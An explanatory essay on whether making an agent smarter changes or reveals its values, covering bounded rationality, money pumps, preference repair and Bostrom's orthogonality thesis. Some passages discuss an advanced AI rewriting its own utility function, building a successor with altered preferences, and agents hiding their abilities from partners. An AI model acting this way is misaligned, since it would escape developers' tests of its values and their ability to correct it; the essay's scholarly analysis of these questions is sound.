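# Does making an agent smarter change its values or reveal them?

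## What would it mean for an agent's values to change because it became smarter?

An agent's values are what it wants for its own sake, as distinct from what it believes, plans or chooses on a given day. Philosophers also call them final goals. Intelligence here means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general" (Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*). When a person, firm or machine gets better at these things, its choices usually change, but it is much harder to tell whether its values have changed too.

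A dealer who sells houses regards any price above $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first acceptable offer. Buyers learn this and keep getting houses for $16,000. Then the dealer becomes smarter, because he studies, buys better software, or has more time to think. When the next buyer offers $16,000, he refuses. Did his values change, or did something else?

When a house seller becomes smarter, perhaps only his arithmetic changes. Suppose that he gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $16,000 or $25,000, and must sell by the third day. On day three he has to take the offer, which averages $20,500, so on day two he should refuse anything below that. If he follows this rule, he can expect $22,750 by waiting on day one, so he should refuse anything below $22,750 that day. His old habit of taking the first offer brings in $20,500 a house on average, and the new policy brings in $23,875.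 The house seller and the general rule come from Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the 1955 paper behind most later work on limited reasoning. The rule is that the lowest price a seller should accept on any day is what he can expect to get if he turns the offer down and sets his later prices well.

But the dealer may have refused because he has always cared what happens to the houses and only now foresees that the $16,000 buyer will knock them down. Or his studies may have made him care about something he didn't care about before.

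### Bounded rationality

Bounded rationality means choosing with limited time, memory, information and computing power, and so often by rules of thumb. Herbert Simon described the idea in a 1953 draft of the house-selling paper and coined the term in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. He was criticizing the model of "economic man", who knows his options, ranks every outcome in a stable order and can calculate which option leads to the best outcome he can reach. Simon thought there was no evidence that anyone does this in situations of any complexity. He estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game. A player looking for a clearly good move rather than the best one could get by with examining fewer than 100 of them.

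The dealer follows such a rule. He takes the first offer that meets a level he considers good enough, which Simon called satisficing. This can be reasonable. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that, under the standard theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π should compute it, even if doing so costs more than the prize.

In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon calls behaviour substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals in the given circumstances, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. If an agent is substantively rational, its goals are the only thing about it that affects its behaviour. So if it accepts a deal on Monday and refuses the same deal on Tuesday, with the same information and in the same circumstances, its goals must have changed, unless it was indifferent between the two choices. This inference fails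 for a bounded agent, which can reverse a choice simply because it thought better the second time.

Simon recounted an experiment that shows how large the effect can be. Subjects watch a random sequence of two symbols, 70% of one and 30% of the other, and earn a reward for each correct guess about the next. The best policy is to guess the common symbol every time, which is right 70% of the time. Almost everyone instead looks for a pattern, guesses each symbol about as often as it appears, and is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The only exceptions Simon knew of were some well-known game theorists, who presumably wanted the reward no more than the other subjects did.

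Simon mostly asked how an agent should behave given its limits. He treated "how its capabilities could be increased" as a separate question, and the puzzle about the agent's values arises only when someone increases those capabilities.

### Values, beliefs and procedure

The question is easier to handle if we separate the parts of an agent that produce its choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for simulated agents that walk through a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. Each agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to how much it likes each outcome, a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, and settings that determine how it plans. The probability that the agent takes an action *a* is proportional to e^(α × EU(*a*)), where EU(*a*) is the utility it expects from *a*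 and α measures how reliably it picks the action it rates highest. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and as α grows without limit, its probability of picking the highest-rated action approaches 1.

The utility function holds the agent's values, the distribution holds its beliefs, and the rest is its reasoning procedure. Together they determine its choices. A capability gain is any increase in an agent's power to reason, predict or plan, whether it comes from more computation, training, tools or self-modification. It first affects the procedure and the beliefs, so the agent makes fewer mistakes, drops false beliefs and looks further ahead. The formula allows the utility function to change as a result but doesn't require it to.

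Two of these agents, Alice and Beth, have similar preferences but act differently. Both prefer a vegetarian cafe to a doughnut shop, and both discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6, the cafe meal is worth 10, and the shop is on the direct route, two steps before the cafe. Four steps before the shop, the doughnut counts for 6/5 = 1.2 and the meal for 10/7, or about 1.4, so both agents prefer the meal. At the shop door, the doughnut counts for 6 and the meal for 10/3, or about 3.3, so they would prefer the doughnut. Alice doesn't foresee this reversal, so she sets out for the cafe and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

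The line between an agent's values and its procedure is partly the modeller's choice. Evans and colleagues count the discounting as part of how an agent plans. Someone else could count Alice's stronger desire for the doughnut when it is close as one of her values. Foresight would then help her act on one value over another, rather than remove an obstacle to her values.

### A value revealed, a value altered, or only a new plan

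If Alice acquires Beth's foresight, she will start walking the long way round, and a neighbour who has only ever seen her eat doughnuts will learn that she cares about the cafe. Her care for the cafe is a revealed value, meaning one that the agent already had but that its choices show only once it reasons better. (Economists use "revealed preference" differently, for a preference inferred from choices as they stand.) The same is true of the dealer who always minded about demolition and has only now worked out what his buyers do with the houses.

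An agent's value has changed if it differs from what the agent valued before becoming more capable, however well the agent now reasons. Bostrom distinguishes people who revise their beliefs about their values from people who change the values themselves. His example of a real change, which needs no gain in intelligence, is someone who decides to have a child and expects to love it for its own sake, though they may not much like children at the time.

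In a thought experiment by dxu, a commenter on the forum post *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, good reasoning leads a machine to build a successor with different values. The machine wants only paperclips, except that it assigns a large negative utility to any future in which a certain string of characters appears on paper. If this aversion makes the string more likely to appear (a rival could threaten to print it, for example), the machine does better by building a successor without the aversion. The same commenter described two other flaws that an improving agent might remove without changing its values: a poor rule for making decisions and a built-in certainty that 51 is prime.

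Often an agent that becomes smarter changes only its plans, so its values are neither changed nor revealed. Suppose a dealer wants money, as all his sales have shown, and he learns to refuse an offer and wait for a better one. His refusal doesn't reveal a value, because his desire for money was never hidden. Now suppose he also likes free weekends and weighs them against income at a fixed rate. Once he is good enough at selling, a weekend's work earns so much that he gives up free weekends altogether. His friends will say he has stopped caring about them, but he would still trade them for income at the same rate.

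In some cases, it is hard to tell whether an agent's values changed or were revealed. Simon remarked that experience may change an organism's pay-off function, since "it doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". This conflates changing a value with discovering one. Eating the cheese altered a value if the pay-off function changed, but if the organism merely didn't know how well it would like cheese, the liking (or the disposition to it) was there before the first bite.

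Someone who sees only that the dealer turned down $16,000 can't tell why. The dealer may have learned to calculate, may have always disliked demolition and now see it coming, or may have lately come to care, for its own sake, about never selling cheap. A change in any of the three components can produce the same refusal, so a single refusal can't show which one changed. Evans and colleagues met the same difficulty with Beth's detour. She may be avoiding temptation, she may have taken the route through random error, or she may want noodles and not know that the noodle shop is closed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, for any behaviour and any set of goals, some planning procedure would produce that behaviour from those goals.

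### Three kinds of exploitation

The dealer's early buyers were exploiting him, meaning that they gained at his expense by using a weakness of his. Such a weakness can be inconsistent preferences, false beliefs or a weak position, and a smarter agent would have to notice something different in each case.

The exploitation that decision theorists usually have in mind works through inconsistent preferences. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, calls an agent exploitable if somebody can offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss of something it values. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for each swap to the thing it prefers. After three swaps, a series known as a money pump, it has what it started with and is three cents poorer. Each trade looks fine on its own, so the agent has to consider the whole series to see the problem.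 Seeing it doesn't tell the agent which of the three preferences to give up. The preferences also have to conflict at the same time. A person who swaps A for B in spring and swaps back in autumn may simply have changed their mind, which is not inconsistent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out.

An agent with consistent preferences can still lose money because its beliefs are false. A woman sells a painting for $50 because she thinks it is a copy, while the buyer knows it is an original. To avoid the loss, she would have to discover that it is an original, or at least wonder why the buyer is so keen. Beliefs can also be inconsistent with one another. An agent that gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and gets $1.00 back whatever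 the weather. To find this mistake, the agent only has to add up its own probabilities. Bostrom observes that it may not bother to correct them. If it expects to meet no clever bookmakers, correcting them takes effort and gains it little, so a smarter agent could see the flaw and leave it alone.

An agent in a weak position may be reasoning well. Suppose the dealer has a debt due on Friday, and the only buyer he has found knows about it. His preferences are consistent and his beliefs are true, and thinking harder only confirms that selling for $16,000 is better than defaulting. This falls outside Bales's definition, because the dealer is better off with the trade than without it. It would help him to find an option he has missed, such as a second buyer, a lender, or a way to make a refusal credible.

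Making a refusal credible may involve changing one's values. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an advanced AI might rewrite its own utility function to bargain better or resist blackmail. The forum post *more on predicting agents* goes further and argues that we should expect an agent to change its utility function as its understanding grows, if only to become less predictable to adversaries who would exploit its simplicity. That seems too strong as a general rule, since an agent can often hide its plans without changing its goals. But a smarter agent in a contest with other agents may have a reason to change what it wants, which a dealer who corrects a sum or a mistaken belief does not have.

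### Why the question matters for AI

Developers can test an AI system's values by observing its choices, and they then build a more capable system or give the same one more time and better tools. People disagree about how this will affect its values. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, doesn't settle what will happen to a particular system. An AI that wanted only tiny titanium cubes would just get better at making them as it got smarter, according to *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The economist Scott Sumner thinks intelligence and ethics rise together and is cautiously optimistic that the pattern will hold for AI, according to the forum post *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, which disputes his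 view. How much the developers' test still tells them depends on the kind of change. If only the plans change, a sound test of the weaker system still describes what the stronger one wants, though it may not reliably predict what the stronger one will do. If a value was present but didn't show, the test missed it. If the values themselves changed, the test was accurate when it was run but is now out of date.

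## If a smarter agent stops being exploited, have its values changed?

It is 1955, and a university has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 a year (contract A). The dean could also give her an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title, so her preferences form a cycle.

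She pays the dean $20 to exchange A for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. Each time she prefers what she gets to what she gives up, but she ends up with the contract she started with and $60 less. Gustafsson tells this story in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), where he argues that money pumps show such preferences to be irrational. The example goes back to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes.

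Now suppose the candidate can look ahead. She knows the dean will make these three offers in this order and will stop as soon as she refuses one. The $20 fees are too small to reverse any of her preferences. She can use backward induction, which means reasoning from the last offer back to the first, as the house dealer did with his three days.

At the third offer, she would choose between having A after paying $60 in total and having B after paying $40. She prefers A to B, so she would accept. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and $60 poorer, while refusing it would leave her with C and only $20 poorer. She prefers C to A even without the savings, so she would refuse. That makes the first offer a choice between C for $20 and A for nothing, and she accepts it. She then refuses the second offer and leaves as an assistant professor, having paid only once.

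The money pump no longer works on her, but she still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Only her planning has changed, although a colleague who saw her lose $60 last time might conclude that she now cares more about money or less about rank.

The defence works for any number of contracts and rounds, as long as a refusal ends the offers. As Rabinowicz explains in *Money Pump with Foresight*, an agent that correctly predicts where its first trade will lead makes that trade only if it prefers the result to what it already has, so it can't end up with something it likes less.

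But foresight protects her only against offers she knows about. Suppose that a year later, when she holds contract C, the dean comes back with three more offers that nobody warned her about. By the same reasoning, she pays $20 for B and stops. If he surprises her again the year after, she pays $20 for A. She has now spent $60 over three years to get back to where she began, even though she planned sensibly each year. Decision theorists don't hold this against her, since anyone can lose to an opponent who knows more. But the fact that her preferences still run in a circle matters to someone trying to predict her.

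### Pumps that work on agents with foresight

By the 1990s, many philosophers thought foresight was a complete defence against money pumps. In 1997, Rabinowicz found one that foresight doesn't stop. He changed one rule so that when the agent refuses an offer, the exploiter makes it again in the next round, until the rounds run out.

If the dean does this for three rounds, the candidate will accept whatever he offers in the last round, because she will prefer it to the contract she holds and no further offers will follow. She will also accept whatever he offers in the second round. So refusing the first offer wouldn't end the trading; she would just make two trades instead of three. Two trades would leave her with B and $40 poorer, and three would leave her with A and $60 poorer. She prefers A to B by more than $20, so she accepts all three offers, even though she knows from the beginning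 that she will pay $60 to end up with the contract she already has.

A weakness in this argument is that, to reason backwards, the candidate has to predict what she would do at points she could reach only by first making a mistake. If she had already made one mistake, it is unclear why she should trust herself not to make another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a pump that avoids this problem.

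In this version the dean first asks for $20 to leave her with A. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange A for B, and if she refuses that, A for C, both for free. Accepting any offer ends the matter. She would accept the last offer, because she prefers C to A. So at the second offer she would be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. That means at the first offer she is choosing between B and keeping A but losing $20, and she pays the $20. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Because she accepts every offer under backward induction, and accepting ends the matter, the argument needs no assumption about how she would behave after a mistake. Gustafsson extends the scheme so that such an agent pays over $1,000,000.

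A candidate without foresight does better here. She refuses to pay $20 for a contract she already holds. She refuses B because she prefers A, then accepts C because she prefers it to A, without having paid anything. Foresight saved the candidate $40 against the dean who went away when refused, but against this dean it costs her $20 and leaves her with a contract she likes less than C. Her preferences are the same throughout, so an agent that becomes smarter may stop losing money or start losing it without any change in what it wants, depending on what sort of exploiter it meets.

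### Sticking to a plan

The candidate might resolve to keep A and refuse everything else. The philosopher Ned McClennen called this resolute choice and thought it a better policy than backward induction. It would protect her from the dean who wants $20 up front, but it is puzzling how she could refuse C at the last offer when she prefers C to A.

Gustafsson distinguishes six explanations in the literature. The dean would see the same three refusals under all of them, but they have very different implications for what she values. She may refuse C while still preferring it, and so act against her preferences. Her resolution may have changed her preferences, so that by the last offer she prefers A to C. She may have made herself unable to accept. Or she may care about keeping her resolutions, or about not being exploited by the dean, and so prefer "A, as planned" to "C, after giving in". If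 she always cared about that, her refusal reveals a value she already had. If she only started caring about it shortly before she met the dean, the value is new.

Gustafsson doesn't think any of these explanations makes circular preferences rational. If the candidate prefers C when she chooses, taking A is irrational. If she can escape the pump only by changing her preferences, the original ones were at fault, so "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". People in experiments don't let themselves be pumped indefinitely, and he suggests that those who revise their preferences have learned the argument's lesson. He also thinks it irrational to mind being a dupe for its own sake, because by the last offer the chance to do better has gone, and a sensible agent ignores losses it can't undo.

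Gustafsson's objection to agents caring whether they are duped is the least convincing of these, at least for the question of what an agent values. Plenty of people dislike being taken for fools and will give up money to avoid it. Gustafsson concedes that he is restricting what an agent may rationally want, which a purely formal theory of decision wouldn't do. If we are asking what an agent does want, we can't rule out such a concern in advance.

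Rabinowicz thinks that resoluteness is a form of self-control, which is useful but not rationally required. He compares an agent at different times to a married couple with shared savings. Suppose the wife prefers B to A and A to C, and the husband prefers C to B. Neither has circular preferences. But an exploiter can trade the wife B for A, then the husband C for B, then the wife A for C, taking a fee each time. The couple would benefit from coordinating, but neither has chosen irrationally.

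Rabinowicz also doesn't accept that being exploitable proves an attitude irrational. Suppose someone has good reason to expect a brainwashing that will leave him too sceptical about some claim. He is right not to treat his future opinion as a guide. A persistent bookmaker can still use the gap between his present and future opinions to guarantee him a loss, even though his present opinion is reasonable. Circular preferences might likewise have good grounds. Rabinowicz admits the comparison isn't exact, since the candidate with circular preferences expects them to stay as they are rather than to get worse.

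### Which rules of consistency have a money pump behind them?

Circular preferences are only one kind of inconsistency. The usual standard for consistency is expected utility theory, in which an agent ranks its options by the probability-weighted average utility of their outcomes. An agent's preferences fit this theory if they satisfy four axioms.

Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Circular preferences violate transitivity. Independence requires that if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A. Continuity requires that if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers B to a gamble between A and C when C is likely enough, and prefers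 the gamble to B when A is likely enough.

Gustafsson offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but as Bales points out, nobody has found one for continuity. The nearest thing is an agent that will not accept any risk of C, however small. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. The agent gets a lower risk for each penny, so it has no guaranteed loss, though its behaviour may look foolish. Bales imagines an AI that violates continuity in this way because it regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. Even so, it might not be easy to swindle. If a swindler promised it an infinite benefit for £100, it could ask whether this was the best way to spend £100 on infinite benefits, and it probably wouldn't be.

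Completeness is disputed. Imagine an agent that can't rank an apple against an orange, even when the apple costs a cent. An indifferent agent would prefer the orange in that case. This agent swaps its apple for the orange, then pays a cent to swap back. Neither swap goes against its preferences, yet it has lost a cent. But it didn't have to make the second swap, so someone who tries to exploit it this way may only end up trading an orange for an apple.

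Gustafsson therefore describes a longer scheme that makes a cautious agent pay. Gustafsson calls an agent cautious if it avoids any option that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better. The exploiter offers to leave the agent with its apple for one cent, then for two cents, and then offers to exchange the apple for the orange at no charge. An agent that refuses all three offers finally chooses between the apple for nothing and the orange for one cent.

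- At the final choice the agent might pay a cent for the orange, so it would rather take the orange when it is free.
- Refusing the two-cent offer therefore leads to the orange. The agent can't rank the orange against the apple with two cents gone, so it might accept that offer or refuse it.
- To make sure that it doesn't lose two cents, it pays one cent at the start.

An agent could escape both schemes by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it had refused to pay one cent to keep the apple, it would never pay two. Gustafsson's argument excludes this policy because he assumes that only the options still open should affect a choice. But a machine's designers seem to have little reason to object if it remembers what it has refused and acts on that memory. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that no exploitation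 argument for completeness works for advanced AI. Bales aims to model how an AI would behave, not to establish how it would actually decide. He suspects that an exploitation argument does work for that purpose, but he leaves the question open.

If no money pump can exploit an agent for having incomplete preferences, the agent can become much more capable and still have pairs of options that it can't rank. If one can, the agent has a reason to form preferences where it had none. Gustafsson distinguishes a real gap in an agent's preferences from a comparison the agent hasn't made yet. He defines a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. So when a smarter agent first compares two options, its ranking may reveal a preference it already had, but if it fills a real gap, the preference is new.

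### Three ways to repair a circle

An agent may also respond to the dean by making its preferences consistent, which is called preference repair. The candidate can do this by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each reversal puts a different contract at the top of her ranking.

| Preference she reverses | New ranking, best first | What she does if she holds A |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | Keeps A |
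| A over B | B, C, A | Pays for B |
| B over C | C, A, B | Pays for C |

So knowing that the candidate will become consistent doesn't tell us which job she will want. She might not even end up with one of these three rankings, since she could also reverse two preferences. If she decided that money always comes before rank, she would rank C first, B second and A last, reversing her preferences for A over B and B over C. Or she could become indifferent between all three contracts.

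Whether a repair changes the candidate's values depends on whether there was already a fact about how much she valued each promotion, from assistant to associate professor and from associate to full professor. She cares about the contracts only for the rank and money they bring, so each ranking implies something about how much the promotions are worth to her. If she ranks the contracts A, B, C, each promotion is worth more than $500 a year. If she ranks them B, C, A, the promotion to associate is worth more than $500 but the one to full professor is worth less. If she ranks them C, A, B, it is the other way round. If there was already a fact about how much she valued each promotion, and her habit of comparing contracts two at a time obscured it, then the right repair reveals a value and the other two are mistakes. If she had never settled how much rank was worth to her, no repair is the right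 one, and whichever she makes adds something to her values.

Gustafsson has another example in which the values behind circular preferences seem clear. Someone wants less sugar in her coffee but also likes it sweet. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so in each of those cases she prefers fewer lumps. But she can taste the difference between one and three, so there she prefers three. Both desires are reasonable, and the circle comes from ignoring small differences that add up to one she can taste. She still has to decide how much extra sweetness justifies another lump of sugar, and she can't work that out from her three preferences.

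One way to choose a repair is to drop the weakest preference. Suppose the candidate would pay up to $300 to have A rather than B, up to $200 to have B rather than C, but only $50 to have C rather than A. It seems natural for her to give up the last of these and put A first. This method requires a common scale for the strength of preferences, and it fails when no preference in the circle is weakest. Rabinowicz gives an example in which an agent compares a hundred options in a hundred respects and prefers whichever of two options is better in more of them. Each option after the first beats the one before it in 99 respects, and the first beats the hundredth in 99 as well. Since every preference in this circle has the same support, the agent has no reason to break it in one place rather than another.

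Looking at all its options at once instead of in pairs may not help the agent. Gustafsson considers a rule for choosing from a whole set when the preferences are circular. It excludes an option only if some rival is preferred both to that option and to everything that option is preferred to. The rule excludes A with a fee when A without a fee is available, but it permits A, B and C. Rabinowicz calls a circle benign if the agent can still make a justified choice from the whole set, and vicious if it can't. Even when the circle is benign, the agent may have several justified choices.

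Preferences about preferences might settle the matter. The candidate may wish that she cared less about money. That counts against her preference for C over A, and if she drops it, she ranks A first. Another candidate with the same three preferences may be ashamed of wanting titles. That counts against A over B and B over C, so she drops both and ranks C first. The dean can't tell the two candidates apart until they repair their preferences. In both cases the repair seems to reveal something about what the candidate values. But when discussing resolute choice, Gustafsson argues that an agent's wish to honour its commitments belongs among its overall preferences. If the same goes for wishes about what to want, the candidate's circular preferences already take those wishes into account, and she can't use them as an independent reason to drop one preference rather than another.

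The order in which an agent notices its conflicts could also decide the result. Suppose the candidate accepts her preferences one at a time and drops any that conflicts with those she has already accepted. If she starts with A over B and then B over C, she has to drop C over A, and A comes first. If she starts with B over C and then C over A, B comes first, and if she starts with C over A and then A over B, C comes first. An adviser who chose which pair to show her first could therefore choose her ranking without telling her anything false. It would be strange to say that she had really wanted her final ranking all along, since a different order of questions would have produced another.

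An agent can also remove a circle from its preferences without changing any of its choices, by describing its options more finely. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. We could say that it prefers a banana to an apple at the first moment, a carrot to a banana at the second and an apple to a carrot at the third. These preferences are consistent, although the agent has still lost three pennies. With enough freedom to describe outcomes, we can make any behaviour fit expected utility theory. So we couldn't infer what an advanced AI would do or what it wanted just from knowing that it maximises expected utility. We would also need some independent idea of what its utility function could contain.

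### Would an advanced AI repair its preferences?

There is a simple argument that advanced AI systems won't be exploitable. Developers will put enormous effort into making them competent, and being exploitable makes a system less competent. Bales thinks this argument proves too much. A system might sensibly leave some of its preferences inconsistent, because consistency has smaller benefits and larger drawbacks than it seems to.

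The benefit is small because an agent with circular preferences loses nothing unless someone exploits them. To exploit an AI that has circular preferences about three rare minerals, someone would have to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the minerals to trade. Gustafsson would consider this irrelevant, since he holds that an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on whom it happens to meet. But he is asking whether circular preferences are irrational, and he says explicitly that he isn't trying to show that consistent ones are useful. Predicting what an AI will do requires estimating how often it will meet someone able and willing to exploit it.

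An AI might meet an exploiter more often than a person would. Bales notes that an adversary could get hold of an AI's source code, which might make some kinds of exploitation more likely. Also, if a company sells one system to millions of customers, they can all look for trades that the system shouldn't accept and tell one another what they find. This weakens Bales's point about hypothetical exploiters, but not his points about cost.

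Making preferences consistent takes effort that a developer or an AI could spend on something else, such as learning to reason about financial markets. It also takes computation, and if an agent describes the world in enough detail, choosing exactly as expected utility theory requires is intractable. Bales doesn't regard this as decisive, because an agent can use a coarser description or an approximation. But a coarser description loses detail, and even a close approximation takes computing power.

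The most interesting drawback Bales identifies arises when the AI itself decides whether to make the repair. Suppose an AI has the candidate's preferences and is designing its successor. If it gives the successor a consistent ranking with A above C, the successor will be willing to pay to exchange C for A. The present AI prefers C to A, so it expects its successor to pay for a worse outcome. The other repairs have the same drawback, because each reverses a preference the AI now has. Bales assumes that the AI cares about outcomes and not about who brings them about; otherwise the argument doesn't apply. The AI also has to weigh this drawback against what it expects exploiters to take if it does nothing. If it expects to meet the persistent dean every morning, it may prefer a successor that disagrees with it about A and C.

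Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder to achieve. A smarter agent can draw finer distinctions and base preferences on them, so it has more preferences to keep consistent. Three options give three pairs to compare and one set of three in which preferences could form a cycle, while a hundred options give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 such sets. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's observation that people break the axioms in various ways while many other animals come close to satisfying them.

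Bales also points to company boards. Suppose one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards still vote by majority in a ruthless commercial environment, presumably because hardly anyone exploits these cycles or because voting has other advantages. Bales describes these considerations as suggestive rather than decisive. That seems right, because a board can notice the cycle and adjourn, and people's inconsistencies may have little to do with how finely they distinguish things.

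He ends up with the weaker claim that pressure to be competent will push advanced AI towards consistency, especially in situations it often encounters, and most of all where exploitation is a real danger. Such an AI could have well-ordered preferences about everything its customers trade with it and still have circular preferences about something nobody has checked. If it stopped falling for the dean's offers, we could infer that it had learned to deal with offers of that kind. It might have done so by repairing its preferences, looking ahead, or adopting a rule against paying for what it already holds.

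### Consistent agents can still lose

An agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still be exploited through false beliefs or a weak position. Bales observes that people usually take advantage of one another in these ways, and an exploiter who finds that an AI's preferences are consistent can try them instead.

Becoming more capable usually helps an agent against deception, but it can weaken its bargaining position. *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) gives an example in which easier computation has this effect. Two players each decide whether to factor a large number. A player who factors it earns 1. A player who doesn't earns 3 if the other player does, but if neither does, both lose 10. Player 1 has an ordinary computer that can't factor the number, and player 2 has a quantum computer that can do it effortlessly. Player 2 knows that player 1 will never factor the number, so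 player 2 has to do it. Player 1 earns 3, and player 2 earns 1. This is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by switching alone.

If player 1 then gets a quantum computer, the old equilibrium still exists, but there are two new ones in which player 1's expected payoff is only 1. In one, player 1 factors the number and player 2 doesn't. In the other, each factors it with probability 11/13. Player 1's inability to factor the number used to work as a threat. The computer removes that threat, so a player who fears the worst equilibrium would refuse the computer even if it were free.

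The result is limited because the new computer makes a worse outcome possible but not certain. In another of Seeman's games the loss is certain, but the player receives a subsidy for one of his actions rather than better computation. The subsidy lowers his payoff in the only equilibrium from 3 to 0. Seeman also proves that making computation easier never leaves a player worse off in a two-player game where the payoffs always add up to the same total, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. The danger arises when the players share some interests, as they do in most bargaining.

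A student can benefit from being, or seeming, less able than his partner. Say two students share an assignment of ten questions, and each gets a point for every question that either one solves. The weaker student finds the last three questions too hard to be worth the effort. The stronger one knows this and does all ten, so the weaker student gets 10 points for no work. If he became as able as his partner, there would be another equilibrium in which he did all the work and ended up with 9 after subtracting the cost of his effort. He would still want points and an easy life, but he could be worse off. Seeman uses the same effect to explain why some people pretend to be less able than they are. If the weaker student improved and kept quiet about it, his partner would keep doing the assignment and would see no change in him.

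## Are an agent's goals independent of its intelligence?

Pressure to be consistent may make an agent's preferences more coherent, but that doesn't let us predict what the agent will want. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, neither does knowing how intelligent it is. Bostrom writes, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, each point would be a possible agent. One would be a genius that wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

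The thesis depends on Bostrom's narrow sense of intelligence, in which an agent can be highly intelligent and still hopeless at judging which ends are worth having. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday, although he minds the agony as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man might still be a flawless planner.

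Bostrom adds some qualifications. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated goals. A goal also has to be connected to the agent's decisions, which takes processing power. An agent that can modify itself and badly wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. In a footnote, he says that a combination of goal and intelligence may be possible without being easy to build.

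Bostrom argues that an extremely intelligent agent could still be cruel, even if the belief that cruelty is wrong can motivate an agent on its own. The agent could have a stronger desire that overrides the belief, or it could never acquire the belief. His argument doesn't rely on David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, though if Hume was right, believing that cruelty is wrong wouldn't be enough to move an agent to act.

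### Possibility, ease and stability

People use the name "orthogonality" for three claims. The possibility claim is that a highly intelligent agent could exist with more or less any goal. The ease claim is that an agent with any such goal would be no harder to build than an equally intelligent agent with some other goal. The stability claim is that an agent keeps its goal as it becomes smarter.

Bostrom's thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal doesn't settle whether a particular agent will keep its goal as it becomes smarter. Similarly, every age group in a country may include voters for every party, but it doesn't follow that anyone votes for the same party all their life. Or there might be only two possible goals, making paperclips and making staples, and the only way to become smart might be an upgrade that swaps one for the other.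 Smart and stupid agents could then exist with either goal, but no agent would keep its goal through the upgrade.

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes whether an intelligent agent with a given goal is possible from how easy it is to create one. In its strong form, the thesis is that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of computing how to achieve the goal. Yudkowsky imagines an alien that credibly offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of them, which is a good reason to think that the same planning skill can serve any goal. But we would be making paperclips for the money, so the example doesn't show that it is just as easy to build an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake.

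Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reads the strong form as a claim about the length of computer programs:

length of agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

If each extra bit halves the chance of finding a program, a goal that takes 20 more bits to specify is about a million times less likely to be found. A goal that reuses concepts the agent already needs for thinking would take fewer extra bits than the formula implies. Some goals would then be more likely than others to occur with high intelligence, even if every combination of goal and intelligence were possible.

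The name "orthogonality thesis" causes some of the confusion. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which is a much stronger claim than "possible in any combination". *Orthogonality is expensive* takes the thesis to mean that designers can cleanly separate an AI's goals from its intelligence, and argues that building an AI this way would be inefficient. A commenter replied that the thesis they knew claims only that, for any goal, some possible AI would pursue it.

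### Armstrong's defence

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the possibility claim and explicitly leaves stability aside. He concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". The exceptions include an agent that wants to be much less efficient and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to use.

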